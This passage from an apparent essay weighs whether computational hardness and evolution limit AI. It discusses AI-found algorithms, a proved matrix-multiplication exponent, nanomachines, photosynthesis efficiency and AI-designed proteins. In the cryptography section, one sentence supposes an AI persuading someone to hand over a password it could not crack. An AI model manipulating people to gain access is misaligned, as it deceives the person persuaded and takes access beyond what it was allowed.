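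The fraction falls extremely slowly. Even with 10^80 variables, one for each atom in the observable universe, it is about a half if we use base-2 logarithms. Szeider showed that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input a computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems, according to Computational Complexity.

The algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for many other problems. The best methods for choosing numbers that add up to a given total, which is the van problem without the whole-kilogram condition, still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and those for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n. Translating either problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Computational Complexity adds that a similar improvement for all of NP would need a far faster algorithm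 for 3-SAT.

The refutation therefore gives AI no new practical power, and P versus NP remains open. But it removes some of the confidence that the hardness argument relied on. Computer scientists had used the exponential-time hypothesis to derive many other limits, such as how quickly one can find a group of k people in a network who are all friends with one another. These limits may still hold, but the hypothesis no longer justifies them.

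### Proved and conjectured limits

AI disproved other conjectures that autumn, but it also proved new limits. The table, based mainly on posts from Computational Complexity, shows the position in early December 2026.

| Proposed limit | Status |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | False |
| Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n^2 steps | False, since n^1.9992 is enough |
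| Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n^3 steps | False for whole-number distances, since n^2.9995 is enough |
| The permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n | Proved |
| Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions | Proved |
| P ≠ NP | Open |

The second and third refutations have little practical effect. For a list of a billion numbers, going from n^2 to n^1.9992 would save less than 2 percent of the work, even if the new method had no overhead. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing the old conjectures with weaker ones, such as a limit of about n^1.5 for the three-number problem, though AI may also refute those.

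Gasarch's post includes an unpublished draft from two years earlier that gives reasons to believe each conjecture. For the three that failed, the main evidence was that many people had looked for a better algorithm without finding one. P ≠ NP had further support, because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all the others. Fortnow estimates that there are tens of thousands of these problems, while Gasarch estimates that the conjectures about the three numbers and the shortest routes each covered only 15 to 20 equivalent problems. The refutations are therefore a serious warning about expert consensus, but weaker evidence against P ≠ NP.

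Ten years earlier, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had cautioned that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Proofs of limits are also easy to get wrong, because they have to cover algorithms nobody has thought of. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected one supposed proof of P ≠ NP because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

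Even a valid proof may apply only to certain kinds of algorithm. The permanent of a table of numbers is the same sum as its determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic proved the permanent of a large table can't be calculated quickly using only additions and multiplications.

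However, an ordinary computer can also work on the individual bits of the numbers, and the proof does not show that this would be just as slow. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out the same gap in the limit on multiplying tables, although Gasarch expects that limit to also hold for computers that work on bits.

### Worst cases and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but Fortnow notes that existing programs could still work well on the problems people care about. Even if P = NP, the algorithm that proved it could be too slow for anyone to use.

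All three of Pebblebed's examples have large practical cases that people can solve. Mathematicians have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points. The van problem is closely related to packing a bag, and it is easy when the weights are whole kilograms. The standard method for logical formulas is conflict-driven clause learning. When the program reaches a contradiction, it identifies which earlier choices caused it and adds a rule against repeating that combination. This method can be extremely slow on some formulas, but it handles many large ones from industry.

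Chess shows that even a proved limit may not matter. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play on an n-by-n board takes exponential time. Programs still beat every human on the ordinary board, because they only have to play better than their opponents. If a limit applies equally to people and machines, we can't infer from it how far below it people are.

The argument that hard problems will box AI in is strongest in cryptography, where designers deliberately choose problems whose typical cases seem hard. Hardness in typical cases requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst cases. Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. This seriously weakens Pebblebed's claim that hard problems will box AI in on all sides. A hard problem also blocks only those who try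 to solve it, so an AI that couldn't decrypt a file might still persuade someone to hand over the password.

Computational hardness is therefore a good argument against the idea that a superintelligence could calculate anything, but it is much less reassuring about a machine that is merely far better than people at a wide range of ordinary tasks.

### A ranking without a single scale

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the sceptics that intelligence isn't a single number. They write that more hardware may not always produce a smarter machine, and a smarter machine may not always gain more power, because abilities can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason why these limits should lie close to the human level. Humans are far ahead of chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence isn't a single number either.

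Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that something can be real and dangerous before anyone defines it. People made fire long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire can burn people who know no chemistry. Over thirty years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none, so there is clearly some difference to explain. They use "intelligence" for the abilities themselves, whatever process produces them.

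The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a large gap in intelligence is possible, but not that another exists above humans. Deutsch could answer that people crossed the only threshold that matters when they became able to explain things. If so, machines could still get very far ahead of us in degree. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a qualitative gap, but much of their concern would remain if machines were only faster, more numerous and equipped with better methods.

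Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also needs no common scale. If one system does better than another in every domain, it ranks higher however we weight the domains. Yudkowsky considered this kind of partial ordering for minds with equal resources. It makes "more intelligent than us" testable, provided people can agree on the domains and how to measure success in each.

"Far more intelligent" is harder to define, because the size of a lead has meaning only within a domain. Rating points can express it in chess, and time or cost can express it in research, but one measure can't be converted into the other. The ordering also doesn't rank uneven systems, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange" intelligences. If a machine surpasses people at nine kinds of work and fails at the tenth, its overall rank depends on how the tenth relates to the others. The machine may be worth more than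 any person if the ten jobs are separate, but if they are successive stages of one project, it can't finish the project without human help.

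## Claims about surpassing evolved and human designs

A better product does not prove that its designer is smarter. The product may be worse in other respects, and a mediocre designer can beat an excellent one by having better materials. Yet people who claim that machines will be smarter than evolution or human engineers usually cite a product that is better than an eye, a leaf or an algorithm.

### Evolution as a search process

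Biological evolution works like a search through possible organisms. Mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, supply new candidates, and sexual reproduction combines mutations from different parents. Through natural selection, genes that help organisms leave more descendants become more common.

Natural selection does not favor a mutation for benefits that depend on later mutations. Suppose an organism has 100 offspring on average. One mutation alone would reduce that to 98, another alone would reduce it to 97, and both together would raise it to 110. Selection tends to remove each mutation when it appears alone, so the combination rarely gets a chance to spread. An engineer who knew these numbers would make both changes at once.

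Evolution makes up for some of this with a vast number of parallel trials. Earth has roughly 10^30 bacteria. If each had tried a new protein every hour for four billion years, they would have made about 3.5 × 10^43 trials. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so that would be enough trials to cover every chain of 33 amino acids, but not every chain of 34. Insulin, a small protein, has 51, and haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has 574.

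Evolution therefore can't have found these proteins by exhaustive search. It succeeds because most new candidates are small changes to working proteins, and such changes often produce another working protein. Lenat's program AM relied on a similar property of the language Lisp.

Evolution's search is slow. A useful mutation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N, where s is the advantage it gives. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, consider a mutation with a very large advantage of 3 percent. It takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and about 921 for a population of a million. (They print 2,763 for the larger population, which fits an advantage of 1 percent.) At 25 years per generation, 921 generations take about 23,000 years. The mutation also has a 94 percent chance of dying out by chance before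 it spreads.

### What "smarter than evolution" could mean

"Smarter than evolution" can mean producing a better product, searching faster or covering a wider range of designs. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects. Yudkowsky and Soares note that aircraft can carry cargo 10,000 times as heavy, at more than ten times the speed. Engineers developed aircraft in decades, while flight took millions of years to evolve. As for range, people use wheels widely, but freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, always as parts of molecular machines, because a half-built wheel is usually useless.

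Faster search and better products don't always go together. An engineer who made a perfect copy of a leaf in ten years would have searched much faster than evolution without making a better product.

Evolution scores very differently under the five definitions of intelligence. By Newell and Simon's standard, it has little intelligence, because mutations occur whether or not they would help, and its only selectivity comes from starting near designs that work. It also scores poorly on Chollet's measure, since it needs an enormous amount of experience to produce each new skill. Under Yudkowsky's definition, it is less intelligent than human engineers because it is so slow.

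Legg and Hutter's measure is harder to apply. If we treat evolution as an agent and surviving descendants as its reward, it has succeeded in oceans, deserts and the human gut. But it can test designs only in the real environment, where failures lower its score.

People who see general intelligence as a collection of tools credit evolution with making the collection. Evolution is itself a short, general procedure, but it took four billion years, which is too inefficient to support the compact hypothesis.

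It is also hard to say how often engineers beat evolution. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposes comparing the best evolved and engineered designs for 32 problems, from hovering to storing energy. The plan was to find when engineers first matched evolution's performance and, separately, how much energy or mass their designs needed to do so. The page lists no results, so people on both sides still mostly argue from examples they chose.

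### Cannell's claim that biology is near its limits

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on LessWrong, thinks evolved designs are much harder to beat than the example of aircraft suggests. He believes evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, meaning that improving them in one respect makes them worse in another. His examples are cells, which process information using close to the minimum energy; eyes, which can detect single photons; and brains, which he thinks operate near several physical limits.

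The argument about cells starts from Landauer's principle, which is that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Cells power much of their work with ATP, a molecule that releases nearly 30 times as much energy. One critic suggested that this gap left room for a tenfold improvement.

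Cannell replied that the theoretical minimum energy only gives an unreliable bit, and a simple calculation supports him. Random heat can push a molecule over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. At the theoretical minimum of kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the stored bit is no better than a coin toss. At 20 kT, about the energy of one ATP molecule, the probability falls to about one in 500 million. The physicist Jeremy England calculated in 2013 that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat physically required to copy itself.

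If Cannell is right, what he calls strong nanotechnology is impossible. He means artificial cells that do everything living cells do, but at least ten times better, for instance by copying themselves much faster with much less energy. Only a weaker kind would be possible, which he regards as just bioengineering.

Pareto-optimality is a much weaker property than it sounds. If 1,000 designs get random, independent scores on two criteria, only about seven are Pareto-optimal on average. With three criteria, about 29 are, and with ten, about 765. An organism has to grow, feed, repair itself, resist disease and reproduce, so it could easily be Pareto-optimal overall while being poor at a particular task.

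In a related objection, Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and neuroscience, wrote that plants and people each use their own technology to solve their own problems, and he doubted that treating this as a race was very useful. Engineers can often drop a requirement that an organism has to meet.

Bacteria illustrate both sides of the argument. In 2019 Rudi Schuech and colleagues compared the shapes of bacteria by how efficiently they swim, how well they sense chemicals and how easy they are to build. Nearly all the species they examined were Pareto-optimal. This is good evidence for Cannell's view in one case, but a company that grows bacteria in a tank of sugar could ignore ease of building and choose a shape that would not survive in the wild.

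The same applies to brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Even if no machine could do better with 20 watts, a data centre that draws a gigawatt has 50 million times as much power.

The eye is more disputed. In vertebrates, the nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole at the back, which creates a blind spot. In octopuses, the nerves lie behind those cells, so there is no blind spot, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the more sensible design. Cannell answers that the vertebrate arrangement leaves room for cells that compress the image before it enters the narrow optic nerve. In a 2009 modelling study, Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier found that the vertebrate arrangement saves a lot of space in small eyes, although in large ones the octopus arrangement may be better because it scatters less light.

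The eye is therefore weak evidence of bad design. Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example, the giraffe's laryngeal nerve, which runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up to the throat. It is about 15 feet long, and signals take ten to twenty times longer than necessary. The route was direct in fish, and no single small mutation could reroute it as necks grew longer. The detour has no obvious benefit for giraffes.

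### Machines made of stronger materials

Yudkowsky and Soares think microscopic machines could be much better than cells, mainly because proteins are a weak material. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times, and perhaps hundreds of times, weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond. They argue that this weakness made proteins easier to evolve, because a mutation can slightly change a loosely held shape without ruining it. Rigid structures would have offered fewer useful small changes. Engineers don't need a material that improves through random errors, so they can use stronger ones.

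This plausibly explains why evolution relied on proteins even if better materials exist, but it doesn't show that stiffness is always better. Many enzymes must change shape to work. Organisms also make some stronger materials, such as bone and wood, with the help of proteins.

Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell suggests how far engineered cells might outperform evolved ones. It is a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum (the mineral in sapphires), a thousandth of a millimetre across, holding oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas estimated that the walls could withstand 100 times that pressure. The spheres would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells, so a person could hold their breath for nearly four hours. Freitas also considered how each sphere would get power from glucose, sense its surroundings and avoid settling out of the blood.

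Nobody has built the machine Freitas designed. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that his exact design might not work, but they point out that only one of the many possible designs has to. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes other machines that have not been built, including a gear made of about 3,500 atoms. A factory would build them by putting atoms directly into place. Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse, such as computers made of sliding rods, so better ones may be possible.

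These calculations are decent evidence about what physics allows, but much weaker evidence that anyone could build the first factory. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Proteins can already shape other materials, so they might help make the first tools for handling single atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence could work out the rest, mostly by thinking and without lengthy experiments.

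Drexler's and Freitas's examples conflict with Cannell's claim less than they seem to. Drexler's factories would double in number every hour, while some bacteria can do so in about 20 minutes. Freitas's spheres carry oxygen better than red blood cells, but the body makes about two million red cells a second from food and couldn't make the diamond spheres. Cells may be close to the best possible machines for making more cells from common ingredients, but far from the best at many other jobs.

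### Three reasons an evolved design may be improvable

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) recommends judging a proposed enhancement to the human body partly by asking why it has not already evolved. The paper develops an earlier one by Bostrom and Sandberg, and it accepts three kinds of answer.

One reason we may be able to improve on an evolved design is that circumstances have changed, so an old compromise no longer suits us. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used even more could have been dangerous. Most people in rich countries can now easily get the extra calories, so a change that gave them more mental energy might be worthwhile.

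Evolution may also have been unable to produce an improvement, or may not have had time. No organism is likely to evolve diamond tooth enamel. The appendix may be a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected, so selection can work against shrinking it gradually. Even when every step helps, evolution can be slow. A mutation with an advantage of 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

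Inheritance can also prevent the best result. One copy of the sickle-cell gene helps protect people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Ideally, everyone would have exactly one copy. But if both parents have one, each child has a 25 percent chance of getting none and a 25 percent chance of getting two. Natural selection can't change these odds, but doctors could screen embryos for those with exactly one copy.

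The remaining answer is that we want something different from what selection favours. Contraception is useful to people who want to plan their families, but carriers of a gene that let them become infertile at will would probably leave fewer descendants, so it is unsurprising that we did not evolve that ability.

Bostrom and colleagues also use their question to argue against assuming that an enhancement will help. Drugs that keep people awake would be an obvious improvement if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists poorly understand. They advise caution unless there is a good explanation of why we haven't evolved to sleep less. An explanation that appeals to evolution's limits must also show that evolution couldn't have achieved the same result in any other way. For example, evolution can't make silicon chips, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't have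 improved memory by other means.

None of the three answers requires an engineer to be more talented than evolution. Bostrom and colleagues compare the engineer to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude rain collector. The converted car collects rain better than the original, but nobody would call the technician a better designer than BMW's engineers. A machine that outperforms an organ is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the machine's designer is more intelligent than evolution.

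### Photosynthesis against solar cells

Cannell and Byrnes disagreed about whether engineers capture sunlight much better than plants. Byrnes proposed comparing plants with a system that uses electricity from the best solar cells to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, a process called electrolysis. The cells turn 39 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity, and electrolysis can store up to 95 percent of that electrical energy in the hydrogen, so the system could store about 37 percent of the energy in sunlight (0.39 × 0.95).

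Comparing photosynthesis with a solar cell that powers electrolysis is fairer than comparing it with a solar cell alone, because plants store energy and a solar cell does not. Blankenship, Tiede and colleagues use the same approach and warn that comparing the two efficiencies is "not a simple issue".

The plant's efficiency depends on the stage at which we measure it. About 53 percent of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths a plant can use, a leaf captures about 70 percent of that, and about 76 percent of the captured energy remains after the next stage. This leaves 0.53 × 0.70 × 0.76, or 28 percent, of the sunlight's energy in ATP and NADPH, the molecules that first carry it inside the cell. A textbook published by Macmillan gives a similar maximum of about 24 percent.

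Turning that energy into sugar loses about two-thirds of it. BioNumbers' *Maximum of the energy in sunlight being converted to chemical energy* puts the limit for sugar at 8 to 10 percent, although *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* mentions an estimate of 12 percent.

The plant then uses some of its sugar to stay alive. Zhu, Long and Ort calculated in *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008) that at most 4.6 percent of the energy in sunlight can end up in the body of a C3 plant, such as wheat, and at most 6 percent in that of a C4 plant, such as maize. Real crops reach only about 2 and 3 percent respectively in good conditions, according to *Improving crop yield potential*. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* puts the annual global average between 0.25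 and 1 percent.

| What we count as the plant's output | Share of sunlight | Advantage of a 37% system |
|---|---|---|
| First energy carriers | 24–28% | 1.3–1.5 times |
| Sugar | 8–10% | 3.7–4.6 times |
| Biomass, theoretical maximum | 4.6–6% | 6–8 times |
| Harvestable biomass, a common estimate | 3–6% | 6–12 times |
| Biomass, crops in good conditions | 2–3% | 12–19 times |
| Average over the planet and the year | 0.25–1% | 37–148 times |

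Cannell could defend his view with the first row and Byrnes could defend his with the fifth. The engineers' figure also depends on the equipment assumed, since it combines a laboratory record with nearly perfect electrolysis. An ordinary panel with 20 percent efficiency and electrolysis at 70 percent would store 14 percent of the solar energy it receives. That is about half what a plant stores in its first energy carriers, but roughly five to seven times what a crop stores.

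The fairest comparisons are between the maximum for each, or between ordinary equipment and ordinary crops. In both cases, engineered systems store about five to eight times as much energy as plants. But the products aren't interchangeable, since people can't eat hydrogen or run a car on the ATP in a leaf.

In 2016 Daniel Nocera, Pamela Silver and their colleagues tried to come closer to what a plant does by combining solar-powered water splitting with bacteria that turn hydrogen and carbon dioxide into liquid fuel. Scientific American reported that their system was about 10 percent efficient, compared with 1 percent for a plant making glucose. Engineers made the part that captured the energy, but most of the chemistry that turned it into fuel had evolved in the bacteria.

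Bostrom and colleagues' question helps to explain the gap. Plants have no way to make the layered semiconductors in the best solar cells, and natural selection favours leaving descendants rather than storing energy. In full sun, a leaf may have to discard up to 80 percent of the light energy it absorbs, because its later chemical reactions can't keep up and the excess would damage it. Plants also grow from seeds and repair themselves, so they need no factories. Photosynthesis captures energy at an average rate of about 130 terawatts, 6.5 times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

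### The limit on matrix multiplication

A human design is easier to judge when we know how good the best possible design is. Mathematicians have known this limit for matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing, since November 2026. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total.

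In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so one can split a large matrix into four blocks, split each block again, and so on. Doubling the matrix width n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which gives about n^2.81 steps. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the method uses about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

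The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the running time of any method for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, which Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described as the goal. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2, although he saw no strong argument either way.

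By 1990 people had lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.376, and over the next 36 years they lowered it by less than 0.005, to 2.371177. According to OpenAI, its AI then brought the bound below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. On 24 November OpenAI released what it says is a proof that no method can do better, as *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains. If the proof is correct, the exponent is exactly 9/4 and the goal of reaching 2 was impossible.

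In October Rafael Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a simpler proof of the faster method, which shows where the saving comes from. It begins with polynomials. Suppose we need the products AP₁, AP₂ and AP₃. We multiply A by P₁ − zP₂ and by P₂ − zP₃, then add the first result to z times the second. The terms with AP₂ cancel, leaving

AP₁ − z²AP₃.

If the polynomials are short enough, these two parts contain different powers of z, so we can read both off and recover AP₂ by subtraction. Two multiplications then produce three products, but the polynomials are longer, which cancels the gain. The trick becomes worthwhile with more products, because a gap opens between the two parts and part of one extra product fits inside it. This way, c multiplications yield c + 2 outputs.

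By repeating this in many variables and converting the saving to matrices, Pass gets as close as desired to the exponent

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 2 this is 3, no better than the ordinary method. For c = 10 it is about 2.367, which beats the record from before September. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

The proof that nothing can beat 9/4 is by contradiction. Maier explains that a faster method would make it possible to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size. The existence of such a proof shocked Aaronson even more than the answer did, because he had expected finding one to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

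Human researchers may have been stuck in something like a local optimum. Most records since 1990 came from refining the same method, and Quanta Magazine reported in 2021 that the method had reached its limit. OpenAI's AI started from polynomial multiplication instead, though its proof relied on a theory that Strassen had published in 1988. As with the Jacobian counterexample, people soon found a simpler explanation.

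AI has found a matrix multiplication algorithm with a lower exponent than any human method, and no future intelligence can lower it further. In practice, almost nothing has changed. If constant factors are ignored, reducing the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would make multiplying million-by-million matrices about five times faster. But Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are so large that older methods will still be faster on any matrix a computer could store.

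### Proteins designed with AI

Proteins offer a more direct comparison between AI and evolution, because both work with the same material. In 2025 Jeffrey Ruffolo and colleagues at the company Profluent described OpenCRISPR-1, a gene-editing protein designed with a language model. They trained the model on over a million natural CRISPR systems, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses. The new protein differs by about 400 amino acids from Cas9, the natural protein most often used in gene editing.

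In tests on human cells, OpenCRISPR-1 made edits at the intended places in the DNA in a median of 55.7 percent of cases, compared with 48.3 percent for Cas9. At unintended places, its median was 0.32 percent, about 95 percent lower than Cas9's 6.1 percent.

This is strong evidence that Ruffolo and colleagues improved the protein for gene editing, a purpose natural selection had never favoured. It is not strong evidence that the new protein would be more useful to bacteria. Viruses mutate, so a bacterium may benefit from a protein that still cuts when the match is imperfect, whereas a doctor editing a patient's genes wants as few mistaken cuts as possible.

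Another result from 2025 mainly shows a faster search. Thomas Hayes and colleagues used a language model called ESM3 to design a green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. Their first success was about 50 times dimmer than a natural one. A second round, starting from that protein, produced one about as bright as natural versions, though slower to start glowing. Only 58 percent of its amino acids matched those of the closest known fluorescent protein. The researchers estimated that natural evolution would need over 500 million years to produce a difference that large.

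That number makes the achievement sound larger than it was. It is an estimate of how long natural proteins take to drift that far apart, not how long evolution would need to find a protein that glows. ESM3 had also learned from billions of natural proteins, so its search started from what evolution had already produced. By Chollet's measure, this is a large prior. In a fairer test of independent design, researchers would ask a model for a protein with a useful function that no natural protein performs, then count how many candidates they had to test.

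### Two cases under the five definitions

The table shows how each definition applies to one evolved design and one human design. The first case compares engineers with evolution at storing the energy in sunlight, and the second compares AI with mathematicians at lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication.

| Definition of intelligence | Engineers against evolution | AI against mathematicians |
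|---|---|---|
| Selective search | Engineers win, because they tried far fewer designs | Unclear without a count of the ideas each side tried |
| Success across all computable environments | Undecided, because one task adds only a small part of the score | Undecided for the same reason, even though 9/4 is the best possible result |
| Optimisation divided by resources | Engineers win easily on time, but their lead in output depends on what we count | AI has the better exponent, but comparing costs requires a price for decades of human work |
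| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Engineers needed fewer trials, but they already knew physics and could study leaves | Unclear, because the AI had learned from earlier human research |
| A collection of specialised tools | Both have produced many other tools, so neither is narrow | AI has solved problems in many branches of mathematics, but this result alone could come from a narrow tool |
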